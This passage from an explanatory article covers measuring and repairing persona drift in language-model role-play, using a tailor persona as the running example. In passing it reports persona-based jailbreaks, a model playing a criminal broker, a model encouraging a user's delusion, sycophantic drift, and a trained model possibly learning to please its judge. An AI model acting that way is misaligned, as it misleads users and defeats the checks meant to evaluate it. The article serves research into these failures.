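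It isn't enough that one change is clearly above zero and the other isn't. The tester has to compare the changes themselves. Style fell 40 points further than cultural framing, and the interval for that difference, from 19 to 61, excludes zero. Memory fell 10 points further than cultural framing, but there the interval runs from −12 to 32, so nobody should report that her memory fades faster than her customs. (These sums treat the tests as independent. If all the probes branch off from the same forty conversations, it is safer to calculate the interval by resampling whole conversations.)

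The tests may also differ in range, which the broken profile makes it possible to correct:

share retained = (passes at turn 40 − passes with the broken profile) / (passes at turn 0 − passes with the broken profile)

Style retains 18/36 (50%) and cultural framing retains 29/31 (94%), so the difference between them doesn't come from the scale. For values, the same formula gives 4/5 (80%), but this is based on a range of only five conversations.

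Running all four tests on every broken profile is also worthwhile. The profile that puts excitement first, for example, should not change the style score. If the score drops from 38 to 25, either the new priorities have changed how the model talks or the style judge is marking replies down for their advice. People can find out which by reading some of the replies without seeing the judge's marks.

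Style and cultural framing have so far dissociated in only one direction. To look for the other, the tester could replace the errands with forty turns of bargaining over wedding halls, with August always the cheapest month. If Mei Ling then booked 14 August but still wrote in short, dry sentences, she would have dropped her custom while keeping her style, and one test being harder than the other could no longer explain the results.

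## Repairing a persona that drifts

In the invented results, Mei Ling's style had faded badly by turn 40. To restore it, a developer can add reminders to the prompt, train the model, adjust its internal activity or give it a memory outside the conversation. Which of these is likely to work depends partly on why the persona faded.

### Three suspected causes

The oldest explanation is that the profile loses its hold on the model's attention. While writing each token, a language model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In their 2024 experiments with pairs of chatbots, Li and colleagues tracked the share that went to the system prompt:

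*π*(*t*) = Σᵢ₌₁ˢ *α*ₜ,ᵢ

Here *α*ₜ,ᵢ is the weight on token *i* when the model writes token *t*, and *s* is the length of the system prompt. In the part of Llama 2 7B that they plotted, this share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one. They point out that this result shows only that fading attention and drift occur together.

They then raised the share from *π* to *π*ᵏ, with *k* between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The larger Llama 2 70B followed its instructions better after this change. This is stronger evidence, although extra attention to the instructions might help regardless of what caused the drift. The model's score on a general-knowledge test fell as the adjustment got stronger.

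A persona can stay consistent as the transcript grows. In *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role-play in simulated story worlds, six models with written personas averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 for their characters' knowledge, relationships and traits, and the typical run showed no decline. Without a written persona, the models moved away from the character as the transcript grew. The personas may have held partly because a story repeatedly requires models to portray their characters, unlike a list of errands.

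Another explanation is that models drift back toward the assistant character that companies train into their chatbots. This fits the return to the default that Luz de Araujo and colleagues found over 100 turns. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in the internal activity of Qwen 3.5 9B. They had the model reflect on 720 conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant, and subtracted its average activity as the assistant from its average as the user. The difference is a direction that represents the user's role. When the model then played users in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, its activity along this direction fell over the conversation with all four kinds of prompt. But detailed profiles also lowered the activity slightly, so low activity doesn't necessarily mean that the model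 has lost its persona.

Models also tend to agree with the people they talk to. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that every component that lets a chatbot adapt to its user can also let agreement build up. Abdulhai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a teacher model easily talked simulated students into a learning style that was easier to teach. But agreement can't explain every case, since the personas with ADHD traits faded while talking to a friendly listener who mostly asked questions.

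None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes. A tester can get some idea by varying the conversation. If Mei Ling gives up her values only when her niece argues, the likely cause is the model's tendency to agree. If forty turns of errands change her but forty turns about her childhood don't, a return to the model's default assistant behavior is a more likely cause than length alone.

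### Reminders in the prompt

In September 2026, Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations. The personas were students with strong or moderate ADHD traits, describing a school day to a friend. After every four messages, four model judges scored the traits from 0 to 54. They read only those four messages, so earlier turns could not raise a later score.

Some conversations had reminders after messages 8, 16 and 24. In others, a reminder came only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. Each reminder stayed in the model's input for only one reply.

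| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Later decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| The same two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| The whole profile | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| The whole profile | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| An instruction about the traits that had drifted | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

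Waiting for drift before sending a reminder brought no overall advantage, and the typical conversation then needed four or five fixed-text reminders instead of three. A detector can react only after the persona has drifted. Repeating the whole profile worked somewhat better than the two sentences, but the difference was not significant for the strong or the moderate personas taken separately.

The specific instructions did much better. A separate model compared the current rating of each of 18 traits with its first rating, read the last four messages, and wrote two to four sentences about what to change. For Mei Ling, such an instruction might be:

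> "Your last two replies opened with praise and averaged 18 words a sentence. Answer the next question in short sentences. Don't praise or reassure her."

The 87% probably overstates how well this method works, because the instructions targeted the same 18 traits that the judges scored. The method also corrected the persona toward its own first score rather than its profile, so a persona that was wrong from the start would stay wrong. Only the version that waited for drift used specific instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their content from that of the extra monitoring. It also didn't measure whether the corrected conversations sounded natural.

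Most of the remaining loss came early. By the fitted rate of decline, only about 1.6 of the 7.7 points these personas lost came after the second score, when reminders could first take effect. A developer might therefore give Mei Ling her first reminder within three or four turns, though Leins and colleagues didn't test a schedule that early.

The effect also wore off quickly. When the whole profile was repeated on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points across intervals that contained a reminder and fell by an average of 5.19 across the others, which include the steep fall at the start. A tester who scored only the reply straight after each reminder would greatly overestimate the persona's consistency. More frequent reminders also have drawbacks, since repeating the system prompt in the 2024 experiments took up room in the context window and lowered general-knowledge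 scores.

### Rewarding replies that match the profile

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to play students, patients and conversation partners. After ordinary fine-tuning on sample dialogues, the model wrote new conversations, and a judge checked each of its replies against its character's profile. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then used these verdicts as rewards, adjusting the model in small steps to make rewarded replies more likely. The model received the whole conversation so far as input, so it could learn to stay in character late in a dialogue as well as at the start.

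| Setting | Prompt-to-line consistency before training | After fine-tuning only | After PPO | Relative gain from PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 58.5% |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 | 20.6% |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 | 37.6% |

The largest gain was in open conversation, where fine-tuning alone had already reached 0.980 and the rewards added almost nothing. The rewards made a real difference for students and patients. Patients still drifted after training, from 0.953 in the shortest dialogues to 0.877 in the longest, but less than before (0.738 to 0.571). Another method, which learned from replies labelled good or bad, left patients at 0.339, well below the untrained model, so training on a consistency signal can reduce consistency if the method is wrong.

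The same kind of judge supplied the rewards and the final scores, so the model may partly have learned to produce whatever that judge scores highly. Human ratings supported the improvement but covered only ten dialogues. General instruction-following hardly changed, with a win rate of 22.5% against 22.9% on a standard test. A judge gave the trained patients only 40% for adapting to the conversation and 35% for informativeness, but without matching scores for the untrained model, we can't tell whether training lowered them. The model's evasiveness under PICON's questioning is another reason to check whether other qualities get worse when consistency scores rise.

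### Learning from its own dialogues

A model that trains only on well-written dialogues never has to recover from its own mistakes. *OSPD* (September 2026) deals with this by training a model on dialogues it has written itself. It uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher:

1. The student receives a character summary of about 100 tokens and writes a reply.
2. The teacher has a full profile of about 2,000 tokens. It goes through the student's reply and calculates, at each position, how likely each possible next token would be.
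3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
4. The teacher slowly takes on the student's changes, so that the target doesn't jump about.

A second stage hides the character's knowledge, style and history from the student's summary, so the student has to learn them. The main training loss is

loss = Σₖ [(1 − *α*ₖ) KL(student ‖ teacher) + *α*ₖ KL(teacher ‖ student)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The weight *α*ₖ is close to 0 when the teacher puts most of its probability on one choice for token *k*, and close to 1 when it spreads its probability over many. The first term pushes the student toward the teacher's most probable word, while the second keeps some probability on every word that is plausible under the teacher. If a fuller profile said that Mei Ling sewed wedding suits, the teacher would give "suits"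 a probability near 1 but would spread its probability over many ways of saying hello.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and trained it mainly on characters from novels. Every method had only the short summary when tested:

| Training | Consistency at 10 turns | Consistency at 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Rewards for consistency, as in Abdulhai and colleagues | 86.0 | 74.0 |
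| OSPD | 88.2 | 83.0 |

On CharacterBench, which scores role-play from 1 to 5, OSPD reached 3.51, compared with 3.39 for the reward method and 3.00 for ordinary fine-tuning. On the persona consistency part of CharacterEval, OSPD scored 3.49 and the reward method 3.47. The researchers reimplemented the reward method and report no uncertainty from repeated training, so small differences are weak evidence. The slower decline over 60 turns is more convincing. Replacing the student's own dialogues with other dialogues lowered the CharacterBench score to 3.29, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. This supports the idea that a model needs training on its own mistakes.

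OSPD would add little for Mei Ling because her profile is only about fifty words long. A teacher given the "full" version would have no extra information, so the developer would first have to write a more detailed profile. Like the reward method, OSPD also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial chatbots.

### Steering the model from inside

In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tried to keep models in their default assistant character by changing the models' internal activity as they write. They reported results for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

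To find the direction, they had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role had five system prompts and the same 240 questions, which made 1,200 replies. After discarding replies that didn't take on the role, they averaged the model's internal activity for each one and calculated

Assistant Axis = average for the default assistant − average across the roles

Roles such as consultant and analyst lie near the assistant's end of this axis, while roles such as hermit and ghost lie near the other. The researchers then tracked each model's position, without assigning it a persona, in conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed near the assistant's end during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well (*R*² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is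 perfect prediction) but poorly predicted how far it had moved since its previous reply (0.10).

Requests for instructions or explanations pulled models back toward the assistant persona. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a criminal information broker, and several ordinary questions of this kind returned it to the assistant's normal range. This may help explain why personas weaken more when users give the model tasks than when they interview it.

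To limit movement along the axis, Lu and colleagues set a floor:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activity at one layer, *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it. If the floor *τ* is 5, the formula raises a position of 3 to 5 and leaves a position of 7 unchanged. Setting the floor near the assistant's usual position in several layers cut harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to get around safety training by nearly 60%. Scores on four tests of general ability did not fall overall. In a replayed conversation with a user who had come to believe in a conscious AI, Qwen stopped encouraging the delusion.

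The same floor could make Mei Ling's drift worse, because it holds the model near the default assistant, the character she is drifting toward. In Llama, "sarcastic" and "flippant" are among the five traits least like that assistant, and a dry old tailor needs some of both. Lu and colleagues didn't test the floor on harmless assigned personas. But with the floor in place, Qwen kept playing the information broker while refusing the unethical requests, so a floor doesn't necessarily erase a role completely.

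Steering models away from the assistant made them take on roles more fully, but a strong push made Llama and Gemma lapse into mystical, theatrical prose. Jeong and colleagues steered their simulated maths students toward the user's role and got caricatures. Real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages, compared with 39.4% for the unsteered model and 57.2% for the most strongly steered one. When the prompt described a particular student's writing style, the strongest steering also lowered similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20 out of 5. A general push away from the assistant might therefore turn Mei Ling into a theatrical old woman without her individual traits.

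### A memory outside the conversation

An external memory stores facts in a separate file or database and puts the relevant ones back into the model's input. It is the natural repair when a fact has dropped out of the context window or a summary has left it out. It can also record details that the model invents, so that a persona with thirty years in the shop doesn't later claim twenty. Labels like those in ReverieMem can also keep the niece's secrets from her aunt.

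A test that the OSPD researchers ran before training shows both the benefit and its limit. GPT-5.1 scored the untrained Qwen model's role-play out of 100:

| Aspect of the character | With the short summary | With the full profile |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 43.9 | 72.4 |
| History | 42.8 | 68.5 |

Supplying the missing facts raised the scores a great deal, but they stayed well short of 100 even with all the facts in the input. Models in MemReal-Bench likewise used the right memories in only about half of the situations that called for them. Leins and colleagues suggest that drift, too, may involve failing to act on the profile as well as failing to retain it.

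If Mei Ling says "No peanuts for him" and then recommends apam balik, retrieving the allergy again won't help. A better entry says when the fact matters and what to do with it:

> "The grandson is allergic to peanuts. Use this whenever anyone chooses food for him. Check fillings and sauces as well as names."

The developer can also have a second model check each food suggestion before the niece sees it. This makes each of those replies slower and more expensive, which is easier to justify for an allergy than for a taste in noodles.

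### Matching the repair to the failure

If a claim already fails at turn 0, the developer should rewrite the profile first. For claims that fail later, these are reasonable first attempts:

| What failed | First repair | What it could damage |
|---|---|---|
| Style | An instruction about the last few replies, from early in the conversation | Useful warnings, if replies become too short |
| Values | The ranking restated as a choice, such as "When a steady income and an adventure conflict, advise the income" | Her ability to sympathise with the other side |
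| Cultural framing | The rule with its dates written out, and a check on any date she proposes | Other people's weddings, if she applies the rule too widely |
| Memory | An external entry that says when to use the fact | Relevance, if she mentions peanuts when asked about trains |

Training is worth considering if several properties fail across many personas and the developer can access the weights. Steering is currently the least suitable method for an assigned persona.

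Whichever repair the developer chooses, all four properties need retesting, because a repair aimed at one can change the others. Training on style alone left one role-playing model worse at respecting the limits of its character's knowledge. Suppose that a reminder tells Mei Ling to answer in no more than twelve words, and the tester repeats the forty conversations with a more tempting surf school in the values test. The results might be (the numbers are invented):

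| Property | Passes at turn 40 without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 20 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Values | 31 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Cultural framing | 35 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Memory | 28 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

The persona's voice is back, but more of her snack lists now contain peanuts. Her memory score fell by 25 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 4 to 46, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps the limit on reply length leaves no room to consider what is in each snack. The developer could limit sentence length instead and test again.

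The retest should use the same scripts and include replies between reminders. If a judge's verdicts guided the repair, a different judge or human readers should score the result.

### When the persona ought to change

All these repairs can make a persona too rigid. A sample dialogue from Abdulhai and colleagues shows how rewards for consistency can penalise a justified change. Henry, a construction manager, hides his feelings behind humour and thinks talking about them is a waste of time. After several patient questions from a therapist, he admits he is afraid people will find out he is "not as put together" as he pretends. The judge marks this reply as inconsistent with his profile. Training on that judgement would teach the model that Henry must never open up.

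This objection is serious for a simulated patient. A counsellor who practises on patients who never respond to good therapy will learn that nothing works. But a patient who recovers after two kind sentences is just as misleading, and the training was meant to fix that problem. It is better to reward change that has a sufficient cause. The judge then needs to see the conversation as well as the profile, because Henry's admission makes sense only after the therapist's questions.

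The profile can help by stating which changes are allowed, what can cause them and how far they go. Mei Ling's could include this exception:

> "You will not hold a wedding in the seventh lunar month. If a parent of the couple may die before the month ends, you will accept a quiet signing at the registry, but no banquet. You still speak in short, dry sentences."

The tester can then check the exception in separate branches:

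| What the niece says | Faithful reply |
|---|---|
| "His father may not live until September. Could we marry in August?" | "Registry. No banquet. Go and see his father." |
| "The hall is half price on 14 August." | "Cheap for a reason. September." |
| "Please, Aunty. Everyone else has agreed to August." | "Then everyone else can come in September." |

Testers should also check whether each exception spreads to cases that don't justify it. In a longer conversation, the niece can mention the dying father at turn 20, then ask at turn 40 about a cousin whose parents are healthy. If Mei Ling now accepts an August banquet for the cousin, the persona has drifted, because the reason for the exception doesn't apply.

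A profile can't list every good reason to change, and a long list of exceptions would be harder for the model to follow. When Mei Ling changes her mind for a reason the profile doesn't list, a person should read the conversation up to that point and decide whether the reason justifies the change, preferably without knowing which repair the persona has received.
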